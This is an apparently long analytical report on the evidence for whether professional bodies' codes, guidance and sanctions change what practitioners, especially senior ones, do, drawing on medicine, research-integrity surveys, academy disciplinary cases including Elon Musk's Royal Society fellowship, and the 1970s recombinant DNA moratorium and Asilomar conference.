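Learned societies might have been expected to study whether codes of ethics change what practitioners do, since their members are researchers. In 1999 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed 126 scientific societies that its staff thought likely to have done something about research ethics, and received 46 usable replies. *The Role and Activities of Scientific Societies in Promoting Research Integrity* (2000), the report of a conference that AAAS held with the US government's Office of Research Integrity, gives the results.

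Of the 46 societies, 34 had some kind of ethics statement. The contents were patchy:

| Provision or activity | Share of the 46 societies |
|---|---|
| Any ethics statement | 74% |
| Programme at annual or regional meetings | 41% |
| Ethics committee | 37% |
| Procedures for reporting misconduct | 26% |
| Obligation to report misconduct | 24% |
| Duties of mentors and supervisors | 20% |
| Workshops | 17% |
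| Mentorship programme | 7% |

These figures probably overstate what societies in general were doing, because AAAS chose societies it expected to be active, and 63% of them did not send a usable reply.

When AAAS asked societies how they judged whether their ethics activities worked, three said they used surveys, two cited informal feedback, and a few others cited measures such as event attendance. The societies still rated publications and meeting sessions among the most effective activities and ethics committees among the least. The conference report calls these ratings "seat-of-the-pants judgments" and adds that it was unclear what would count as effectiveness.

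Between 2002 and 2006, a government programme run by the Office of Research Integrity funded 39 projects on responsible research at 33 academic societies. The office was especially interested in projects that would produce guidelines, policies, committees, conferences and teaching materials. Evaluation was not on that list, so the programme was better suited to expanding what societies did than to finding out what worked. In *The role of scientific associations in promoting research integrity* (2003), Anderson and Shultz argued that the nature of societies' relationships with their members limits what they can achieve, and that societies should build ethics into the support they already give their disciplines.

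In 2007 AAAS and the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US national academies, surveyed AAAS members in the life sciences about dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. According to the council's report, *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), the answers suggested considerable support for oversight that scientists themselves design and run. They also suggested that scientists needed clearer guidance about which research was of concern and what they could do about it.

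In the NAS-AAAS survey of life scientists on dual-use research, some respondents said they had already changed their research because they were worried about misuse, even though no guidelines called for it. Most surveys of codes do not collect such reports of past conduct. But Ronald Atlas, who presented the findings, warned that the response rate was low and that nobody could be sure the respondents were typical of life scientists, according to *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of the survey's launch. People who worry about misuse are presumably more likely to answer questions about it, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such changes are, though decent evidence that they happen.

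### Which features seem to help

**Enforcement.** Some of the evidence that sanctions matter comes from a 1987 experiment by Laczniak and Inderrieden, which Kaptein and Schwartz describe. Business students acted as managers working through a pile of letters and memos, and the results suggested that a code affected their decisions only if it came with sanctions. But a classroom exercise can make punishment look more certain than it is. Participants at the AAAS conference heard that it was far from settled whether enforcement deters misconduct by scientists. They also heard that societies avoid enforcement because investigations are expensive, the people involved may sue, and junior scientists may be afraid to give evidence. Societies that do investigate often keep their findings private, which weakens any deterrent. The American Society for Microbiology had one of the more credible penalties,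 since it could bar a plagiarist from its journals for up to five years and inform the scientist's employer.

**Managers.** *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) is the most detailed study of what makes a code effective. Kaptein surveyed 2,390 Americans at organisations with more than 200 employees, 71% of whom said their employer had a code. Respondents reported how often in the past year they had seen, or known at first hand of, misconduct such as misleading customers or offering improper gifts. They also rated their managers on six points, including whether the managers were good role models, set reasonable targets and would respond properly to wrongdoing.

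Having a code explained about 2% of the variation in observed misconduct. Kaptein thought this was a maximum, because employees who had never heard of their company's code would have counted as not having one. Ratings of managers were much more strongly related to misconduct, with correlations of −0.52 for local managers and −0.47 for senior ones (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Frequent messages about the code did little once he accounted for whether employees found them clear and useful. Where both local and senior managers had low ratings, neither the code's contents nor the way the company communicated it made a significant difference.

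The figures for managers are probably too high. One of the six points was whether managers "would never authorize unethical or illegal conduct to meet business goals", and the misconduct that respondents reported included misconduct by managers, so Kaptein's two measures partly overlapped. Someone who has just watched a colleague cheat a customer will also think less of the boss. There is some experimental evidence that managers influence conduct, however. In 1979 Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students behaved more ethically if they had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour than if his letter did not mention it. Kaptein and Schwartz count this as evidence that codes work, but it supports the influence of leadership at least as well.

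This is awkward for professional bodies, because they do not choose anyone's manager. The equivalent in science is the head of the laboratory. According to the AAAS report, trainees largely copy what their leaders do and pay less attention to what they say. A code might therefore work mainly through a few senior people, if it can influence them at all.

**Training and advice.** A 1994 American survey by the Ethics Resource Center, also covered in Kaptein and Schwartz's review, found that a code without other support had a negative effect on how employees saw ethical behaviour in their workplace, but that the effect was positive when there was also ethics training and an ethics office. Employees may have taken a code that nobody mentioned again as a sign that management was not serious. Or the code may have made them better at noticing existing misconduct, an explanation Kaptein raises for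 a similar result of his own.

The ACM experiment offers a hint that real examples may change decisions, although seeing the code of ethics did not. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that reduced pollution only when it detected an official test. After the questionnaire, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the scandal. None of those 19 had been willing to write software to evade a test, while the published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 had been. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned Volkswagen, and 42 were willing to write the software, including 21 who had seen the code of ethics.

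McNamara and colleagues took this as a reason to try teaching developers about well-known disasters. The idea is reasonable, but the researchers did not control which students knew about the Volkswagen case. Students who follow the news may be more careful in general, or may have guessed what the question was testing. An experiment that taught the case to a random half of a class would be cheap and much more informative.

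**Support for people who refuse.** McNamara and colleagues note that some of Volkswagen's software engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The evidence on this kind of support is the least encouraging. In a 1982 experiment by Ford and colleagues, participants imagined that their boss had made a serious error in a report that made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss wanted them to sign his version and destroy the correct figures. Half learned that the company's code granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The other half learned that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

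Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective, while Kaptein and Schwartz thought the experiment showed only that a manager's influence is stronger. The difference matters little to an engineer deciding whether to sign. Amnesty protects an engineer who reports a boss from formal punishment, but the engineer would still have to work for that boss. A professional body could in principle offer more, such as a lawyer or help finding another job, but there seems to be little research on whether that would persuade more people to refuse.

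## How much influence do they have over senior practitioners?

Senior practitioners are the established people who direct others' work or decide what is published and released. Professional bodies can try to influence them through guidance or the threat of punishment. Senior practitioners also influence the bodies by chairing committees, editing journals and choosing who joins. A surgeon might help to write a guideline, ignore it in her own operating theatre and never face a penalty, so each kind of influence needs its own evidence.

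Nearly all the measurements of this influence come from medicine. Researchers can count how often doctors follow advice because doctors make the same kinds of decision thousands of times, hospitals and insurers keep records, and clinical trials have often settled which decision is right. The head of a laboratory, by contrast, may decide only once in a career whether to publish a dangerous result, and nobody records the papers that laboratories chose not to write. The medical findings probably transfer best to routine work, such as testing and record-keeping, and worst to rare decisions with very high stakes.

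Most of these studies also define seniority by age or years since qualifying, so they would count a 60-year-old family doctor who works alone as senior, but not a 38-year-old who runs a large research group.

### Do senior people follow the guidance?

Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed studies published between 1966 and mid-2004 and found 62 sets of results relating doctors' performance to their age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. More experienced doctors tended to do better in only two.

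| What the studies measured | Sets of results | Worse with experience on at least some outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| Patients' health, such as death rates | 7 | 4 |

One of the better studies of doctors' knowledge asked 1,211 doctors about treatments for heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which trials had discredited. Older doctors had been slower to follow changes in the advice.

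The largest screening study surveyed 3,436 doctors about cancer tests that several organisations all recommended. For doctors who had graduated more than 20 years earlier, the odds of following the recommendations were 0.62 to 0.72 times those of more recent graduates. If 80% of the more recent graduates complied, about 71% to 74% of the older group would, a modest gap that would still leave most older doctors following the advice.

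There were exceptions. In a study of 454 doctors, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave more appropriate care than both newer and more experienced colleagues. In another study, older doctors were more likely than younger ones to order a recommended urine test for patients with diabetes.

The results on patients' health are less certain than those on knowledge. In the strongest of these studies, which covered 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the studies in the review also compared doctors of different ages at a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether doctors decline or each generation keeps practising what it learned in training.

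Later research has produced mixed results. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, a 2021 review of 52 studies, found no clear link between experience and the overall quality of care, but experienced doctors did better on safety, particularly in surgery. Two large studies of Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, show a similar split between hospital doctors and surgeons. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) examined hospital doctors who work in shifts, so that patients rarely choose who treats them. Of patients whose doctor was under 40, 10.8% died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those whose doctor was 60 or over. Age made no difference among doctors who saw many patients. *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (Tsugawa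 and other colleagues, 2018) found that mortality fell slightly with the surgeon's age, from 6.6% for surgeons under 40 to 6.3% for those aged 60 and over.

The evidence that older doctors give worse care is mixed, but there is fairly strong evidence that they know less about recent recommendations. The gap in knowledge matters more to professional bodies, because they issue recommendations. Part of the problem may be how doctors read research. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* reports that older physicians were worse at critical appraisal, and suggests this as a possible link between long experience and poorer results.

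Practitioners can know and agree with professional guidance without following it, though. In 1986 a nationally endorsed consensus statement urged Canadian doctors to perform fewer caesarean sections. Lomas, Anderson and colleagues (1989), in *Do Practice Guidelines Guide Practice?*, surveyed Ontario obstetricians before and after its release. Most knew of the statement, more than 80% agreed with it, and about a third said they had changed their practice because of it. But hospital records showed only a slight change in the existing upward trend, and actual caesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the obstetricians had reported. Surveys that ask senior practitioners whether they follow a society's guidance are likely to overstate compliance in the same way.

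### What makes guidance work better?

Most of what professional bodies organise for people who have already qualified is meetings. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 215 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Compared with doing nothing, meetings typically raised by 6.8 percentage points the share of cases in which professionals did what the organisers wanted. The effect on patients' health was about half that size. In the 2009 edition, the median gain was 6 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 1.8 to 15.9. Meetings with higher attendance seemed to work better, and meetings that tried to change complex behaviour seemed to have almost no effect.

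Respected colleagues have somewhat more influence. In trials of "local opinion leaders", researchers typically ask the doctors at a hospital which colleagues they would trust for advice. They teach the guideline to the doctor named most often, who passes it on in conversations, letters and small meetings. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, pooled 24 randomised studies, again for Cochrane. They found that the share of patients receiving the recommended care rose by a median of 10.8 percentage points, with the middle half of the results between 3.5 and 14.6. A gain of that size would raise the number from 50 in every 100 patients to about 61. Flodgren and colleagues could not tell whether patients ended up healthier.

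Lomas and other colleagues ran one of these trials after seeing how little the caesarean statement had done. *Opinion Leaders vs Audit and Feedback to Implement Practice Guidelines* (1991) covered 76 doctors at 16 Ontario hospitals. The guideline advised doctors to offer more women who had previously had a caesarean the chance of a vaginal birth. At some hospitals, committees audited the doctors' records and gave them feedback, but this had made no difference after two years. Where a local opinion leader had taught the guideline, the rate of vaginal births was 85% higher. Obstetricians later became more cautious about such births because of the risk that the womb would tear, so opinion leaders can also spread advice that is later revised.

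Trials like these are the best evidence that guidance can change what established practitioners do, and they show that a society has more influence when it works through someone the practitioners already know. But they pool results for all the doctors at a hospital, so they do not show whether the most senior doctors changed their practice as much as the rest. A society also cannot recruit a respected local colleague to influence the person at the top of the hierarchy, who may well be the local opinion leader.

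Choosing Wisely tested what happens when medical societies advise a whole profession at once. The foundation of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists, launched the campaign in 2012. It asked each society to name five common tests or treatments that patients often do not need. Nine societies took part at first, and dozens more joined later.

Early results were poor. *Early Trends Among Seven Low-Value Services Identified in the Choosing Wisely Campaign* (Rosenberg, Agiro and colleagues, 2015) used insurance claims for about 25 million Americans. Scans for simple headaches fell from 14.9% to 13.4% of the relevant patients, and heart scans for people with no history of heart trouble fell from 10.8% to 9.7%. Two other services became more common, including anti-inflammatory painkillers, whose use among patients with conditions such as heart failure rose from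 14.4% to 16.2%. The remaining three hardly changed.

Later evaluations were only slightly more favorable. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending in the US Medicare Fee-for-Service Program, 2014-2018* (Mafi, Reid and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who received at least one of 32 low-value services fell from 36.3% to 33.6% over four years. It had no comparison group unaffected by the campaign, so the drop may have had other causes. *Choosing Wisely Campaign* (Colla and Mainor, 2017) reported that 21% of American physicians knew of the campaign in 2014 and 25% in 2017. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed attempts to put the lists into practice and concluded that publishing a list is unlikely to achieve much on its own. Health systems that took active steps, such as combining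 several measures aimed at clinicians, often reduced the services. These steps depend on employers, and the societies had no power to order them.

### Does retesting help?

A certifying board can do more than advise, because it can let a credential expire. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) issued lifetime certificates until 1989. Doctors who certified from 1990 onwards had to requalify every ten years, but those who already held lifetime certificates were exempt. Two studies published in *JAMA* in December 2014 used this difference as a natural experiment.

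*Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared 956 internists who certified in 1991 with 974 who certified in 1989. The two groups were at nearly the same point in their careers, but only the 1991 group had to requalify, by 2001. The researchers followed both groups' Medicare patients before and after that date. They looked at hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent, and found no significant difference in how the rates changed. Costs grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to requalify, by about $167 per patient a year, or 2%. Gray worked for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which had an interest in showing that the requirement worked, so the admissions result is probably more believable than the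 cost result.

*Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification and Ambulatory Patient Care Quality* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) compared internists who held lifetime certificates with internists who had to renew theirs, at four hospitals for military veterans. It found no significant difference between the groups on any of ten measures, such as control of blood pressure and screening for cancer. The study was small, with 105 internists, of whom only 34 held lifetime certificates. The veterans' health system also reminds all its doctors about many of these tasks, which would tend to hide any benefit from retesting.

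The doctors in the larger study were in mid-career. Neither study can show what retesting would do for doctors in their sixties, when the knowledge gap is widest, or for heads of department. They do suggest that an examination once a decade changes little in ordinary care, even when it comes with a credential that doctors need.

### How senior people steer the body and the field

The exemption shows that established doctors had influence over the board. ABIM could impose a new burden much more easily on doctors it had yet to certify than on those who already had a reputation and a lifetime certificate. In 2014 it tried to ask more of established doctors, introducing more frequent requirements that included assessments of their own practices. In response, Paul Teirstein, a prominent cardiologist in California, organised a petition that drew roughly 20,000 signatures, and he and others founded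 a rival board with lighter rules. In February 2015 ABIM's chief executive apologised to the doctors it certifies and suspended several of the requirements.

Hospitals expect doctors to hold the board's certificate, yet the board still had to retreat when enough established doctors objected and had an alternative. The retreat doesn't prove the doctors were right, but the 2014 studies gave them some grounds for thinking that the programme wasted their time.

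Established members of a society can also shape its guidance before it is published. Morden, Colla and colleagues (2014), in *Choosing Wisely — The Politics and Economics of Labeling Low-Value Services*, pointed out that some societies had put very little of their members' income at risk. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, for example, named an over-the-counter supplement but no major operation, although surgeons in different places vary widely in how often they replace knees. A society that depends on its members' fees and unpaid work will find it hard to tell them to stop doing what they are paid for. That may partly explain the campaign's weak results, since doctors could follow some lists fully without changing much. In Alberta's accounting profession, too, large firms led the change that the institutes later endorsed.

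In research, senior people may steer a field without holding any office. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 12,935 elite life scientists using markers such as unusually large grants, many citations or membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Of these, 452 died while still active. The researchers compared the narrow subfields in which each of them had worked with similar subfields whose elite scientists were still alive.

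After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published much less in the scientist's subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more there. Many of these newcomers came from other areas and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The most likely explanation is that the star's presence had been keeping them out.

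Gatekeeping seems to have worked more through the stars' allies than through the stars themselves. Very few of the 452 were editing journals or sitting on the main grant panels when they died. Fewer newcomers entered subfields where the star's collaborators controlled journals or funding, and where the remaining researchers were closely knit. Outsiders also seem to have stayed away from subfields they saw as belonging to someone else.

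A learned society that fills its committees and prize juries with stars could reinforce this without meaning to. An outsider who sees the same names on every panel may not bother to apply. But the study does not show that the society would do better without the stars. Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and citations, and had no information on safety or ethics. A star who distrusts a risky line of research may be one reason that nobody pursues it, and some of the newcomers who enter the field after the star dies may be less careful.

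### Can a body punish its most eminent members?

Anaesthesiology provides the clearest case of a professional body threatening to take away something that established practitioners would hate to lose. American states execute people by lethal injection, and courts have sometimes wanted a doctor to make sure that the prisoner is unconscious. The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation since 1980, but few doctors seem to have known about its code. *Physicians' Willingness To Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment* (Farber, Aboff and colleagues, 2001) found that 41% of surveyed doctors said they would do at least one of the things the association prohibited, and only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

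State medical boards had trouble enforcing the rule against doctors taking part in executions. After North Carolina's board said it might discipline doctors who did so, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board had no power to punish them, because state law required a doctor to be present. The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, was not bound by that law. In 2010 it announced that it could revoke the certificate of any anaesthesiologist who took part in an execution, which would have kept them from working at many hospitals.

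No anaesthesiologist appears to have publicly lost a certificate under the rule. It may have deterred some, but few seem to have been willing to take part in executions even before it existed. In 2006, after a federal judge told Missouri to find a qualified anaesthesiologist, the state wrote to 298 of them and none agreed to help. In the same year, two anaesthesiologists in California withdrew from an execution hours before it was due. The board could influence its own specialists, but it had no say over the other doctors, paramedics and prison staff that states relied on instead. Executions continued after the rule, with 43 in 2011.

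An honorary academy's main sanction is expulsion. In 2019 members of the US National Academy of Sciences voted to let its governing council expel, by a two-thirds majority, anyone who seriously broke its code of conduct. The academy first used this power in May 2021 against Geoffrey Marcy, an astronomer known for discovering planets around other stars. In June it expelled Francisco Ayala, an evolutionary biologist. Marcy's university had found in 2015 that he had sexually harassed people, and Ayala's had reached the same finding about him in 2018. Both men had already left their posts. The academy did not act until François-Xavier Coudert, a chemist in France, complained.

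In 2022 the academy barred one of its members, the marine scientist Jane Lubchenco, from its publications and activities for five years. She had edited a paper for the academy's journal although one of the authors was her brother-in-law and she had recently worked with the authors on related research. She was a senior climate official at the White House when the academy sanctioned her, and she kept that job.

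These cases show that an academy can act against famous people when the facts are settled and the offence is personal. The Marcy and Ayala cases depended on investigations by universities, which can question staff and obtain their emails. The universities had also imposed the heavier penalty, years before the academy acted. None of the three cases concerned a decision to build or release something dangerous. It was a court that imprisoned the Chinese scientist He Jiankui after he created gene-edited babies.

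The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, has faced a harder case in Elon Musk, whom it elected a fellow in 2018 for his work on rockets and electric vehicles. He also owns the social media platform X and an AI company, and in 2025 he worked for the American government on deep spending cuts. He is one of the few people running companies that develop high-consequence technologies whom a learned society can formally discipline.

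Their formal power is broad. The Royal Society's *Code of Conduct and Disciplinary Regulations*, agreed in 2022, require fellows not to bring the society into disrepute, and state that what fellows do for another employer may reflect on it. After a complaint, the president appoints an officer to investigate. If there is a case to answer, a conduct committee drawn from the society's council holds a hearing and decides on the balance of probabilities. The council can then issue a warning, require an apology, or ask the fellow to resign and begin expulsion if they refuse.

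However, the regulations define misconduct as behaviour that the council considers seriously injurious to the society's reputation or interests, and their stated purpose is to protect that reputation. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Disciplinary Regulations* (2025) have the same purpose, and state at the start that the academy is not a regulatory body. A council applying such rules has to consider whether acting or doing nothing would harm the society more. Harm that a fellow does to outsiders counts only to the extent that it damages the society.

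By 2024, fellows of the Royal Society had complained about Elon Musk's public statements. One fellow who resigned over them told the Greek newspaper To Vima that the society had taken legal advice and did not think Musk had broken its code. In February 2025 Stephen Curry, a structural biologist, published an open letter of complaint that drew almost 3,500 signatures. Fortune (2025) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a fellow and a pioneer of modern AI, wanted Musk expelled. More than 150 fellows met on 3 March, but Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid* (2025) reports that the meeting ended without disciplinary action. Later that month the society confirmed that it would take none. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025) describes fears that removing him "could do more harm than good" for science and the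 academy.

In September 2025 Musk spoke by video link to a large anti-immigration rally in London. The Royal Society's council discussed the speech and again decided not to discipline him. In *A statement from the President of the Royal Society*, Smith (2025) said the society should not police fellows' personal political opinions, but could and would criticise fellows whose behaviour ran against the values that allow science to flourish. He then criticised Musk by name.

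In *A year of inaction*, Curry (2026) argues that the society has misdescribed the complaint as a quarrel over politics. His main charges are that Musk dismantled X's defences against misinformation and became a leading source of it, and that he helped damage American research agencies and the country's foreign aid programme. Curry points out that the code explicitly covers what fellows do in other jobs. He reports that Paul Nurse, who succeeded Smith as president, wrote to Musk about the concerns and suggested that Musk might wish to resign. Musk did not reply, and the society took the matter no further.

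Supporters of the decision see fellowship mainly as recognition for achievement. In *Astronomer Royal defends decision to keep Elon Musk as Royal Society fellow*, Henrys quotes the space physicist Michele Dougherty, who said that the work on space launches for which Musk had received the honour was "still there". A more general argument for restraint is that a national academy has to advise governments of every party, which becomes harder if it starts to expel people for their political activities. Curry replies that the society also damages its authority if it will not apply its code to its most powerful fellow. Nobody has measured either kind of damage. As of February 2026, Musk was still a fellow.

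The two sides disagree about what fellowship is for, but the case also shows how little the society could take away from Musk, who had not answered its president's letter. He would have lost an honour, whereas a young researcher expelled from a scientific body might lose a career.

### What the evidence supports, and what is missing

Professional bodies seem to have a modest influence on senior practitioners, mostly through other people and institutions. A respected colleague can persuade practitioners to follow a guideline, and a hospital can require them to hold a certificate. When a body relies only on its own announcements, as with the caesarean statement and Choosing Wisely, practitioners barely change what they do. Senior practitioners' influence on professional bodies looks stronger, although the evidence is mainly individual cases and one study of scientific fields.

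The same evidence could also mean that senior practitioners are willing to follow guidance but are out of date. All 12 knowledge studies fit this explanation, as does the finding that older hospital doctors with many patients do as well as their younger colleagues. If this were the only cause, teaching would close most of the gap, but the Ontario obstetricians knew the advice and agreed with it, and their practice hardly changed.

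A more optimistic reading is that senior practitioners have absorbed their profession's norms so thoroughly that professional bodies rarely need to punish anyone. The best evidence for this is the anaesthesiologists who refused Missouri's request, but that request plainly conflicted with a doctor's job, and they lost nothing by refusing. The director of an AI laboratory faces a much less clear line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and may lose money and staff to a competitor by delaying a product.

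Trials of opinion leaders suggest that professional bodies have some influence of their own. Researchers assigned hospitals at random, and doctors who heard the guidance from a trusted colleague changed what they did. But the orthopaedic surgeons' list and ABIM's retreat lend some support to the more cynical view that senior practitioners make sure the rules suit them.

There appear to be no direct studies of whether learned societies change the decisions of research leaders or company executives, which is the evidence needed to choose between these readings. In the experiment with the ACM code of ethics, students and working developers made hypothetical decisions. The medical studies cover real decisions, but mostly by clinicians who do not run organisations. A useful study might compare laboratories whose heads narrowly won or lost election to a society's governing council, and check whether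 their safety practices later diverged. Another could have respected scientists present a new guideline in person to a random half of laboratory heads, and then inspect what the laboratories did.

Many company executives belong to no professional body and have no professional credential to lose. A society can still influence their employees, but an employee who follows its guidance may have to disobey the person who sets their pay.

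## What happened when scientific bodies set limits on hazardous research?

Scientific organisations have several times asked researchers not to do experiments that might be too dangerous. Most researchers have complied, including some who stood to lose by it. But the limits have lasted longest when a government or funder adopted them, or when the experiment was not yet possible.

### Recombinant DNA

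In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from two organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. They could then put it into a bacterium, which would copy it as it multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the part of the work that involved *E. coli*. Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, in 1975 and had to deal with much of what followed.

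By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made the technique much easier, and biologists at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy gave the job to Berg. He soon had more reason to worry, because other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry foreign genes into a bacterium. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

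In July 1974, Berg's committee of eleven scientists, including Baltimore and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. The committee admitted that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers who stopped work could expect to wait months rather than years.

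The committee could not punish anyone, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known. Boyer's and Cohen's signatures probably helped, since few people had more to gain from continuing the research.

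The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, most of them molecular biologists. They spent three days arguing about which experiments were dangerous, with little evidence, because they had stopped the experiments that would have supplied it. On the third evening a lawyer explained how a court might hold them liable for an accident. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the letter that began the pause.

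*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the meeting's agreement that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead as long as the containment matched the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Main safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
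| Low | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | DNA from cold-blooded animals, unless it makes something dangerous |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria | DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might contain hidden viruses |
| High | Air locks, showers on the way out, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to useful antibiotics |

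The newest idea was to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. The scheme gave nearly everyone a way to resume work, and its rules could loosen as evidence came in.

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment and a separate three-level scale for how much scientists had weakened their bacteria. To reach the second level of that scale, they had to show that no more than about one in 100 million copies of a test gene would survive outside special laboratory conditions.

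Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after the Asilomar meeting, its voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". The NIH guidelines gave scientists a financial reason to comply. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that the guidelines were not law and at first bound only research that NIH supported, but an agency could enforce them on anyone it funded, and the other federal agencies agreed to adopt them.

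Enforcement was uneven. In 1977 the public learned that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, had used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and started again, and it suffered little beyond an awkward Senate hearing. By contrast, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH grants and his post as head of a division after he gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

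Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow NIH's guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties, but scientists lobbied against them and none became law. Some cities did regulate it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a citizens' board met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and questioned researchers from Harvard and MIT (Aidinoff and Kaiser, in Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, 2025). The city council then passed an ordinance that went further than NIH's guidelines and required regular inspections. Cambridge became one of the centres of the biotechnology industry, so the scrutiny evidently did not drive the work away.

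NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. By then, specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ, and Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists should have brought in experts on infection much sooner. Scientists had spent two and a half years under rules that proved stricter than necessary. That was arguably a small burden given the uncertainty at the time, but nobody knows how the system would have coped with a real danger.

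Asilomar became the standard example of scientists governing themselves. People who worry about AI have taken an interest in it too, and in 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, released a study of whether the usual story was true, which MIRI's *New Report* (2015) introduces. Critics mostly object to what the organisers left out:

- **The public.** During the meeting Science for the People, a watchdog group of scientists, circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The participants never formally discussed it.
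- **Weapons.** GMWatch (2025), a campaign against genetic modification, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who said that the meeting excluded "possible abuses of the research" as well as the ethics of altering people. Five Soviet scientists attended, and historians have since established that their government already had a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons.
- **Commerce.** Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Officials were still debating who should own such inventions a year later, as NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) records.

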